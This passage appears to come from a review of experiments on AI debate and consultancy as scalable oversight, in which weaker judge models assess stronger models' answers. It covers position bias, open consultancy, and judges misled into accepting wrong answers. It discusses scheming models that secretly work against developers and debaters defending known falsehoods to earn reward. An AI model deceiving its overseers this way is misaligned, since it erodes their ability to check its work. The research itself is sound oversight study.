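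The judges also favoured answers based on their position, more so in debates than in other protocols. Khan and colleagues recommended judging each debate in both orders. When Kenton and colleagues used both orders, average accuracy did not change significantly, so they recommend randomising the order instead. Differences between the tests partly reconcile the two recommendations. In their single-order tests, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was. Kenton and colleagues had already randomised the order, which removes that error. They also generated a new debate for the reversed order instead of reusing the transcript.

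Position bias lowers a judge's accuracy even when the order is randomised. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when it weighs the arguments, but picks by position on one question in five. With a random order, it gets half of those questions right, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. If the bias is stronger in debate than in direct answering, it lowers debate's score relative to the baseline and could hide a small benefit on closed tasks.

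### A weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy

Khan and colleagues had found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested this finding again with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. They ran 512 one-round debates between these debaters, drawn equally from the tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main judge.

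The Elo ratings from the two studies are not on the same scale. To calculate expected win rates, Kenton and colleagues divided the difference in ratings by 500, while Khan and colleagues divided it by 400. A lead of 200 points therefore means an expected win rate of about 72% in the Google DeepMind study and 76% in the earlier one. Kenton and colleagues also fitted the ratings by maximum likelihood instead of minimising squared errors, because maximum likelihood worked better with few games. If the 512 debates were spread evenly over the ten possible pairs of debaters, each pair met about 51 times, and the standard error of a single win rate is about seven percentage points.

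All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On hidden-text tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with a debater's overall rating, and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On closed tasks, the debaters differed less in how persuasive they were and how accurate they made the judge, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer did not clearly grow with rating. Kenton and colleagues describe the effect as weaker and less consistent than in the QuALITY experiments, and suspect that the earlier trend may not generalise well to other tasks.

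A judge who cannot read the text may depend more on the quality of the debaters. This would also explain why the correct side had its clearest advantage on closed tasks, although debate barely helped judges there. Gemini 1.5 Pro could often have recognised the correct answer without help, in which case honest debaters won partly because the judge already agreed with them. This advantage would disappear on questions beyond the judge's knowledge, where supervisors would need it most.

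Kenton and colleagues speculate that models prefer text from their own family, and this bias may also have affected the ratings. Both Gemini judges ranked GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the Gemini 1.0 Pro judge rated Gemma 7B, another Google model, relatively favorably. With only five debaters, one misrated model can change the slope of a trend. The debates were also limited to opening arguments, so the ratings do not measure skill at refuting an opponent.

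### Debates that the judge got wrong

To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen the wrong answer, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA.

| Main cause of the error | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous | – | 6 |
| Judge overlooked part of the question | – | 2 |
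| Judge needed outside information to decide | – | 1 |

On the logic puzzles, the honest debater had often found the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge still picked the wrong answer. The debate had reduced a long argument to one disputed step, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018, but the judge could not reliably settle that step. In the QuALITY debates that people misjudged, the most common problem was that the honest debater had not produced the best evidence. Better debaters could correct that, but they would not help much when the judge ignores a correct objection.

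Half of the TruthfulQA errors came from questions that allowed more than one reading. The side arguing for the false answer won by choosing a reading that suited it. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, so part of the measured error may be due to the dataset.

The sample is small and includes only failures, so it cannot show how often judges used a correct objection properly. The judge was also the same model as the debaters. A weaker judge might make more or different logical errors.

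A 2026 experiment points to the same weakness. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model write solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model decide whether each solution was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model examined the solution independently and could object to it. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

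Debate improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that weighs performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two pairs, the differences were close to zero, and the critic was not much better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did less of their own checking once they had a critic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, for example, did its own checking in 82% of the consultancies it judged correctly but only 31% of the debates. In the three successful pairs, judges checked for themselves in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly.

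In one failed debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks, in which it wrongly claimed that the program treated zero as a special case, and confidently rejected the objection. In a successful debate, the problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so a sum of 3 is impossible for three nodes, but the program would accept it. The judge worked through the example and rejected the solution, which it had accepted without a critic.

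Elasky and colleagues also found that, in the three successful pairs, removing every reply after the critic's first message made no statistically significant difference to the scores and left 94% to 99% of the verdicts the same. This agrees with the result that one round works as well as three. For current judges, the useful part of debate may be a single independent objection that is easy to check.

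### Whether judges need training

Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate despite the closed-task results, mainly because models are less used to weighing two opposing arguments than to answering questions. Developers train models to answer questions and choose training methods partly by how well the models do on question-answering benchmarks, which may raise the direct-answering baseline relative to the debate score. Kenton and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning judges on debates could give debate the advantage over direct answering that it lacked on these tasks.

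Several results fit this explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on closed tasks after reading a debate than when it answered alone, so the arguments must have led it away from answers it could otherwise find. Judges also showed stronger position bias in debates and failed to act on correct objections in the logic puzzles, and both look like weaknesses in judging. Fine-tuning had also made GPT-3.5-Turbo a better judge of Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, though that doesn't settle whether training would help when the judge sees the same material as the debaters.

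Other results count against lack of training as the explanation. If judges were merely unfamiliar with the format, six worked examples in the prompt might have helped, but they did not. This is not decisive, because examples are a much weaker form of practice than fine-tuning. The hidden-text results are stronger evidence. The same untrained judges gained from debates there, so lack of training cannot by itself account for the difference between the groups. A simpler explanation is that hidden-text debaters give the judge facts it does not have, while debaters on closed questions mostly give it arguments, and a weak judge has trouble telling good arguments from bad ones.

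The 2026 results suggest that general ability may partly substitute for special training. Elasky and colleagues did not train their judges, yet the more capable ones checked objections and benefited from them. However, the researchers compared debate with open consultancy, so their results do not show that debate beats letting the judge solve the problem itself. The gains also depended on the judge's instructions. For one of the successful pairs, a simpler prompt reduced debate's lead, partly because the original prompt had told the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject too many correct solutions in consultancy.

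A fair test of Kenton and colleagues' explanation would also require training the baseline. Fine-tuning a judge on debates about science questions could teach it some science or what correct answers tend to look like, and either would raise its accuracy without making it better at judging. Researchers could control for this by training a second copy of the model on the same questions and answers without the debates, then comparing the two on new questions.

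## Google DeepMind's test in which the model picks its own side

On closed questions, debate's clearest success in Google DeepMind's experiments was its lead over consultancy. But in assigned consultancy the model has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which no real assistant has to do. A developer therefore needs to know whether debate also beats open consultancy, in which a single model explains the answer it would itself give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls open consultancy a cleaner baseline because it has no critic but doesn't force the consultant to argue for falsehoods.

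### Fabien Roger's case for open consultancy

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose its answer even when its developers suspect it of scheming, meaning secretly working against them. A scheming model could defend a false answer whenever that suited it, so Roger relies on training to prevent this. The model picks an answer and justifies it, a non-expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model receives that estimate as its reward. Suppose the strongest argument for the correct answer would bring the judge's estimate to 70%, and the strongest argument for the false one would bring it to 60%. A model trained to maximise its reward then has to argue for the correct answer, whatever its other aims.

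After training, the developer no longer needs the judge and uses the side the model picks as the final answer. This fails if the false answer is easier to argue for. A scheming model could then be wrong every time, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that a developer who knew a question was like this should choose an answer at random instead of consulting a model. That reply is less reassuring if the developer can't tell which questions are like this.

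Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. In one of his toy models, arguments for the correct answer are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument is mostly random. A debate compares one argument from each side, so the judge does little better than chance. A consultant who can't predict the judge's reactions does best by always arguing for the correct answer, since those arguments are more convincing on average. Another toy model involves a long calculation whose result is hard to guess. An open consultant can do the calculation before choosing a side, but a debater with an assigned side who did it would prove its opponent's case half the time.

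Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if developers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning. For the science questions in GPQA, he gave 50%. He concluded that researchers should use open consultancy in place of assigned consultancy and check that their debate protocols improve on open consultancy.

The first toy model assumes that seeing two arguments side by side does not change how convincing each one is. Akbir Khan, the lead author of the GPT-4-Turbo experiments, objected that comparing arguments is the whole point of debate. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both in a debate could accept only one. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones on their own, Roger's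 training reward no longer favours the truth. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter.

In another reply to Roger, a researcher who had used the 50/50 assignment defended it as a way to measure how much a judge learns from the arguments. A judge who can already reach 90% by deferring has little left to learn, which makes protocols hard to tell apart. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its side. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people developing debate, but he still wanted a comparison with the best alternative for deciding how to use an untrusted model.

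### Sorting old transcripts by the model's own answer

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate without generating new transcripts. They already had two consultancies for each question, one defending each answer. To simulate the model's choice, they kept the consultancy that defended the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. On hidden-text tasks, the model had the source text when it gave this answer. For open debate, they kept the existing debates and labelled the debater who defended the model's own answer as the protagonist.

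This saved a lot of computing, but it differs from Roger's proposal. The consultant was assigned a side that happened to match its own answer, instead of choosing one. It also wasn't trained to persuade the judge, so the results can't show whether a trained consultant would choose the true answer or the one that is easier to defend. The judge was not told that the consultant agreed with its assigned answer, and may have given its arguments too little weight. Kenton and colleagues also scored the judge's verdict, while Roger would have scored the consultant's choice.

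Open debate, as Kenton and colleagues implemented it, is a new way of scoring ordinary debates. It uses the same transcripts and verdicts, so overall accuracy is essentially the same. Labelling the debaters as protagonist and opponent adds a measure of how often the judge picks the wrong answer when the protagonist argues for it. The opponent always has to disagree, so the judge sees an argument for the false answer even when the protagonist is right. They suggest a future test in which both debaters choose freely and can agree.

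Google DeepMind's first results contained a filtering error because the researchers had selected consultancies using the weak judge's own direct answers instead of the consultant's. They found the error after Roger pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro answering alone.

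### Accuracy overall and on the model's mistakes

The table shows how often the model's own answer was correct and which protocol gave the higher judge accuracy.

| Task group | Model's own answer correct | Overall judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | Higher with open consultancy |
| Closed | 84% | About equal for Gemini 1.5 Pro, higher with open consultancy for weaker judges |
| Images | 71% | About equal (Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge) |

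Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the consultant chose which answer to defend. This supports the objection that consultancy with assigned answers is too easy to beat.

In a smaller experiment, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) found that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a higher expected score in both versions of debate than in any of four versions of consultancy. This score depends on how readily models argue for each answer. The experiment used only one judge and 100 questions, so it is weak evidence against the Google DeepMind result.

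Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the model chose the correct answer, but much worse when it chose a wrong one. The overall scores don't show this difference. Kenton and colleagues report that the consultant was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the opponent made judges more willing to reject the model's answer, especially when it was wrong.

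These mistakes are more realistic than the falsehoods in assigned consultancy because they are answers the model gives on its own. They were also harder to catch. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Assigned falsehoods may also be easier to catch because a model told to defend an answer it would reject sometimes argues weakly or concedes.

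The evidence on mistakes comes from few questions. With 128 questions per task, the model was wrong on about 46 hidden-text questions, 102 closed ones and 37 with images. If a judge catches half of the mistakes, the standard errors of that share are about seven, five and eight percentage points. The closed tasks therefore give the most reliable estimate, and small differences on the image questions would be weak evidence.

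### What a caught error is worth

The following rates are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Out of 100 closed questions, the model is right on 84 and wrong on 16. With open consultancy, the judge gives the correct verdict on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. With open debate, the rates are 83% and 50%.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
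| Right answers accepted, out of 84 | 75.6 | 69.7 |
| Errors caught, out of 16 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 78.8 | 77.7 |

Consultancy produces about one more correct verdict than debate, but debate catches half of the errors, compared with a fifth for consultancy. A judge that accepted every answer would reach 84 correct verdicts, more than under either method, but would catch no errors.

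Which protocol has the higher total accuracy depends on how often the model is right. In this example, debate loses seven points of accuracy on questions the model gets right and gains 30 on those it gets wrong. Debate would have the higher total if the model were right on fewer than about 81% of the questions (0.30 / 0.37). It is therefore more useful where the model makes more mistakes, as long as judges can still catch them at a similar rate.

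If a developer used the verdicts for training and rewarded the model whenever the judge accepted its answer, consultancy would reward 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so being right would raise its chance of a reward by only ten percentage points. Debate would reward 83% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 33 points. The judge that accepts everything has the best accuracy but would reward right and wrong answers equally. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues consider the judge's ability to notice the stronger model's mistakes perhaps the most important result for training. They conclude that rewards from open debate are less likely to amplify those mistakes.

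This argument works best if the model learns general habits, such as checking its calculations, from its average reward over many questions. Wrongly rejected answers then add noise, while wrongly accepted ones can teach the model a trick that keeps working. The argument fails if the model instead learns the judge's preferred answer to each question, because rejecting a right answer then does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. A model trained until it always gave the answer that the judge picked after a debate would be right on 77.7 of the 100 questions, down from 84.

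Total accuracy also matters more when a user acts directly on the verdict and both kinds of error are equally harmful. In the example, such a user would do better to skip the judge and trust the model. Debate looks better again if an expert can review the rejected answers. It sends the expert about 22 answers, eight of them wrong, while consultancy sends about 12, three of them wrong.

The result of the comparison can also depend on the measure. Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate beat open consultancy in three of five model pairs, used macro-F1, which tends to be higher for a judge that balances acceptances and rejections. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses and accepts half of them scores 0.50. One that guesses and accepts 90% scores about 0.40, although both are right half the time. Part of debate's gain of 14 to 16 points may therefore come from a change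 in how often the judges accepted solutions.

### When both debaters can be wrong

One side in open debate is always right when there are two possible answers and the opponent must disagree, but both sides can be wrong on an open-ended problem. Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5 play two participants who each proposed a solution to a coding problem, and measured how often the judge endorsed an incorrect solution. The rate was 30% without a transcript, 39% when the judge heard from each participant in a separate consultancy, and 90% after a debate. The extra errors came mainly from problems where both solutions were wrong. On those problems, the judge's verdict after a debate was correct only 11% of the time.

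Here debate made the judge worse at catching mistakes, the reverse of the Google DeepMind result. A judge watching two sides compete may assume one of them must be right. In the experiments where debate did help with code, Elasky and colleagues used a critic that could agree or disagree with a single proposed solution, so the judge did not have to choose between two bad ones.

### Questioning one model without an opponent

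An opponent helps a judge catch mistakes partly by pointing out what to check. Zhang and colleagues examine mathematically whether a person could catch mistakes without an opponent, by asking one model for details and checking them. In their protocol, the person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks pass. A pass counts as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.

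Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap), then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem, however persuasive the model's explanation is. But if J is large, the organiser may not have time for enough draws.

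More checking creates the same trade-off as adding an opponent. In another example, a person verifies a matrix multiplication either by redoing it or by running five short random tests, each of which exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Using assumed rates of human error rather than an experiment with people, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 6.2% when the person redoes the multiplication and 3.3% with the five tests. But the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct result falls from 93.8% to 91.1%, because each extra test is another chance for the person or the model to make a mistake.

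Their simulations used a second model as the questioner and drew on runs from *Trust but Verify* (2026). In one set, GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged its answers. Gemini accepted 52% of the answers without revision. Of those, 59.0% were correct, compared with 31.0% of the rest. By these figures, Gemini accepted about 67% of the correct final answers and 39% of the wrong ones.

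A questioner can therefore sometimes separate a model's right answers from its mistakes without an opponent, but the benefit was uneven. In mathematics, 76.7% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 27.6% of the others. In engineering, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others, though on only 25 questions. With some other pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues found that acceptance without revision did not indicate accuracy. The questioner did reject most of the wrong answers that the researchers had instructed a model to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro was itself among the strongest models available, so its results are little evidence of how a much weaker judge would do.

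## Smaller tests in which the judge sees what the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that on closed questions, debate gave judges at most a small benefit over direct answering. Other researchers have run smaller tests in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters. In most of these, debate did no better than in the DeepMind study, and in some it made the judge less accurate. In the main exception from 2024, the researchers first trained the judges on debates.

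### GPT-4 in every role

Before they settled on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried to use debate to improve GPT-4's own answers. Two copies of GPT-4 argued for different answers to a question, and a third copy judged. The judge was less accurate than GPT-4 alone on every one of the ten public datasets except TruthfulQA. An opponent who points out the common falsehood behind a question may be especially helpful on that dataset, but the experiment did not test this.

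For the comparison, Khan and colleagues took GPT-4's best score on each dataset from four methods: answering immediately, answering after five worked examples, reasoning step by step, and planning before solving. Picking the best of four scores favours the single model, because part of any top score is luck. If the methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about one standard error above average, which is four points for an accuracy of 80% on 100 questions. The actual advantage was probably smaller, since methods tested on the same questions tend to make some of the same mistakes.

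Debate also had little room to improve results, because GPT-4 scored above 70% on all ten datasets without any examples. Khan and colleagues therefore tried the science questions in GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40% even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. Debate did not help there either. They had the impression that the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case. When one model plays every role and the judge does badly alone, the debaters also know little about the subject.

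A weaker judge avoids this problem, so the team had GPT-4 debate MMLU questions with Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, as the judge. Claude 2 was no more accurate when judging the debates than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough, and recommended repeating the test with the next generation of models.

Valentine, one of the paper's authors, later wrote that he did not consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had trained no models and had spent only a few weeks on the attempt. He added that he would think less of the method if GPT-5 debaters could not improve a GPT-4 judge on tasks where GPT-5 was far better.

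### Debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because debaters on the false side rarely concede there. Conceding, which they call self-defeating behaviour, was a bigger problem on datasets such as MMLU, where it is hard to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer. The debater has to introduce a mistake to reach its assigned answer, and it sometimes then points the mistake out. They could not prevent this by changing the prompts, but expected better results from "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

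Concessions inflate judge accuracy. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of genuine disputes, but the debater on the false side concedes in one debate out of five. If the judge is right every time this happens, its measured accuracy is:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

All six extra points come from the concessions.

A debater concedes when it believes its assigned answer is false, but it can be mistaken. If both debaters always conceded in such cases, the judge would receive the answer they believed, whether it was right or wrong. A weak judge would become more accurate, but no more than if it had asked the stronger model and trusted the reply.

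GPT-4 knew most of the answers, so concessions should usually have helped the judge, yet debate still scored lower than the single model. Concessions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the poor results with GPT-4. They are a greater concern when a study reports a small gain from debate on questions the debaters can already answer.

### School mathematics with seven debaters

*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) sets out three criteria for success. Judges should be more accurate after a debate than when answering directly, and more accurate than after a consultancy. Their accuracy should also rise as debaters become more persuasive.

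They tested these criteria on problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset that Kenton and colleagues also used. They generated 100 wrong answers with false proofs, so that the judge could choose between a right and a wrong solution. Seven models debated, and four models judged, ranging from Meta's small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Each debate had only one turn, so debaters could not answer each other.

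Debate met only one of the criteria, doing slightly better than consultancy. It did not consistently beat direct answering, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. These results agree with Google DeepMind's on closed tasks. However, with 100 problems, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

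The persuasiveness ratings were surprisingly low for GPT-4o and high for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked it sixth, and GPT-4o ranked itself fifth. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first with two judges and second with another. Panickssery and colleagues found some evidence that judges prefer models similar to themselves. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked itself first, and Llama 2 7B ranked the larger Llama 2 13B first. This preference cannot explain why GPT-4o ranked itself fifth.

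One possible explanation is that GPT-4o conceded more often because it could tell when its assigned answer was wrong. This is speculative, because the published results do not include concession rates. If this explanation is right, the ratings partly measure how willing a model is to defend a false answer, and there is little reason to expect them to rise with judge accuracy.

Another drawback of GSM8K is that capable judges can solve most of its problems themselves. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes one way to restore the debaters' advantage on this dataset, which is to let them use a tool that the judge does not have.

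### Judges trained on debates

Kenton and colleagues suggested that debate might beat direct answering on closed questions if judges were fine-tuned for the task. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) tested this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*.

George and colleagues took their questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Each question has ten options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong ones, and the judge chose between that option and the correct answer. The debates had three turns. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on 500 debates with the correct answers, then tested the models on 1,000 questions, judging each debate in both orders.

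The baseline was a "blind" judge, a copy of the same model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers but without the debates. A fair test of Kenton and colleagues' suggestion needs this control.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge, no debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's base model | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
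| Debate between copies of GPT-4o, best-of-4 | 75.2% | 79.75% |

With GPT-4o debaters, the gains over the blind judge were four to seven points. If the scores were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about two points. The smallest gain is therefore borderline, but the others are unlikely to be due to chance.

The positive result depends on training the judge. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did not reach the blind judge's accuracy with any of the debaters. Training failed when the debates came from models of mixed ability, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. George and colleagues presume that the judge learned to ignore the debates, which would make sense if many of them were uninformative.

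It is less clear how much the result depends on the choice of questions. A tempting wrong option makes a question harder for the blind judge and makes the false side easier to argue. Kenton and colleagues had chosen wrong MMLU options at random. But tempting options alone did not produce the result, since the untrained judge failed on the same questions. George and colleagues did not test trained judges with random wrong options. They also had no success with untrained judges on GPQA, which has too few questions for fine-tuning.

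Even with a good baseline, the gain may not come from weighing arguments. A blind GPT-4o judge scored 79.8%, almost the same as the GPT-4o mini judge after reading GPT-4o's debates. The scores would be similar if the mini judge had learned to recognise which answer GPT-4o believed, for example because GPT-4o argued less convincingly for the other one. George and colleagues acknowledge that chat training may limit a model's ability to defend answers it knows are false. A judge given only GPT-4o's answer might have done just as well. Open consultancy would have tested this, but the study included no form of consultancy.

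Much of the mini judge's gain also didn't depend on stronger debaters. Its accuracy rose by 4.65 points with debates between copies of GPT-4o mini, and by 6.25 points with debates between copies of GPT-4o. The debates may have helped partly by giving the judge written reasoning, which the blind judge did not have. GPT-3.5 gained only half a point from debates between copies of itself. GPT-4o gained about three points, which was not statistically significant.

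The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate with debaters that had higher Elo ratings. A reader objected that the judge had been trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it might do worse with weaker debaters only because it was less familiar with their debates. One of the researchers replied that training a separate judge for each debater would give roughly the same trend. Best-of-4 selection did not significantly raise GPT-4o's rating, so the trend comes mainly from comparing different models.

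### Debaters that choose their own answers

In the tests described so far, the experimenters assigned the debaters their answers. Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters write their own solutions in a 2026 study of programming problems and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by the larger Qwen3-8B.

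In one format, two debaters each proposed a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. In the other, one debater proposed a solution and a critic discussed it. For each format, the researchers also ran a matching consultancy and a version where the judge saw the solutions without arguments. They ran the debates and consultancies with and without best-of-4 selection, which gave 16 comparisons across the tasks, models and formats.

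Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions were at least as accurate as judges who also read the arguments, and on the programming problems they were significantly more accurate than judges in either form of debate. Seeing a stronger model's solutions made judges more accurate than solving the problems alone, but reading the arguments as well brought no measurable improvement.

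Debate did the most damage when both proposed solutions were wrong. In such cases, on programming problems with GPT-5-mini, the judge was right 11% of the time after debates and 62% of the time after consultancies. Compared with showing the judge only the solutions, paired consultancies changed 4.6% of the verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of debate's changes, 76% were for the worse, which means that debate made about 16 verdicts in every 100 worse and corrected at most five.

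Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to judges that accept plausible arguments too readily and are too reluctant to reject both solutions. On the programming problems, a judge that accepted every solution would usually have been right, because both of GPT-5-mini's solutions were correct in 82% of rounds.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the dataset. In the original collection of 1,140 programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. Repairing the collection raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points, but a few remaining faults could still matter. If the tests rejected both solutions on 15% of problems, including 3% of all problems where both were correct, the judge should accept both solutions in a fifth of the cases counted as "both wrong". Faulty tests affect every format, so they don't by themselves explain why debate did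 worse. But if a debate convinced the judge that a wrongly rejected solution was correct, the study would count that as an error. The researchers later abandoned this dataset because of the quality of its answers.

The results were more encouraging on the puzzles, where GPT-5-mini's two solutions were both correct in only 44% of rounds. With a single proposed solution, best-of-4 selection raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while its accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only setting in which debate beat consultancy. Selection helped mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. On the programming problems with a single solution, selection favoured consultancy by about two points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that training debaters might help on hard tasks, but they call this speculative because selecting arguments,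 unlike training, cannot change the solutions.

### Design differences that could reverse the result

A few months later, the same two researchers and Goyal published *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairs of models. The two studies used very similar tasks, so comparing them helps show which choices matter.

When the researchers recalculated their results as plain accuracy, debate still led by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairs. The later study's switch from accuracy to macro-F1 therefore does not explain the difference.

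The later study used only the format with one proposer and one critic. The researchers had dropped the two-solution format because debaters whose success depends only on their own solution have no incentive to criticise each other. Dropping it also removes the cases where both sides defend wrong solutions, but that can't account for the whole difference, because debate had also lost to consultancy in five of the eight earlier comparisons with a single solution.

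The judge's ability probably matters more. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies, and debate did not help it in either. The table shows how often each model in the later study solved the problems by itself.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate beat consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Yes |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | No |
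| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | No |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | Yes |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | Yes |

The size of the gap between debater and judge does not predict the result on programming problems. The successful Qwen pair and the unsuccessful gpt-oss pair both have gaps of about nine points. In the successful pairs, where the critic was the better checker, the judge scored within three points of the critic after reading its view, so it had gained most of what the critic knew. Consultancy with a second independent consultant still did worse than debate on the programming problems, so debate's benefit there did not come simply from running the stronger model more often.

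The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was 15 to 19 points higher after a debate than with the solution alone, a baseline that debate had not beaten in the earlier study. When the researchers added competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant had lowered the judge's score.

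On closed questions, a weak judge may gain mainly by learning what the stronger model believes, which would explain most of these results. A critic that can agree or disagree states its belief openly. An untrained judge learns little from debaters with assigned answers, because they don't state their beliefs, but a trained judge may pick up on concessions and half-hearted arguments. When two debaters each defend their own wrong solution, their beliefs mislead the judge. No experiment has isolated this factor, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

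If judges are following the stronger model's beliefs, they will also follow its mistakes, so debate on closed questions offers less protection than its accuracy suggests. The judges trained by George and colleagues would then lose part of their gain if the debaters learned to argue equally well for answers they thought were false.

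## New York University's test of models trained to win debates

The 2018 proposal was about training models to win debates, but Khan et al. and Kenton et al. mainly prompted existing models and picked the best of several arguments. Training is a harder test because, over thousands of debates, a model can learn tactics that it would almost never produce in 16 attempts. Training could also remove the concessions and weak arguments that may have helped judges in earlier experiments, since a debater that concedes loses its reward.

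Arnesen and colleagues ran this harder test with a small model and stories from the QuALITY dataset. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had not found a clear benefit from stronger debaters.

### Anthropic's attempt in 2023

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions in front of a judge that could not read the story each question was about. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each side write a single argument without seeing the other's.

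Each debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for the answer it defended. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80%, the debater for A received ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 and the debater for B received −1.39. One model played both sides and learned from both rewards.

In a second version, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to predict the correct answers, using 1,586 questions. A "blind" judge was trained on the same questions without the debates. The table shows both judges' accuracy on 500 other questions.

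| Training step | Judge with debates | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

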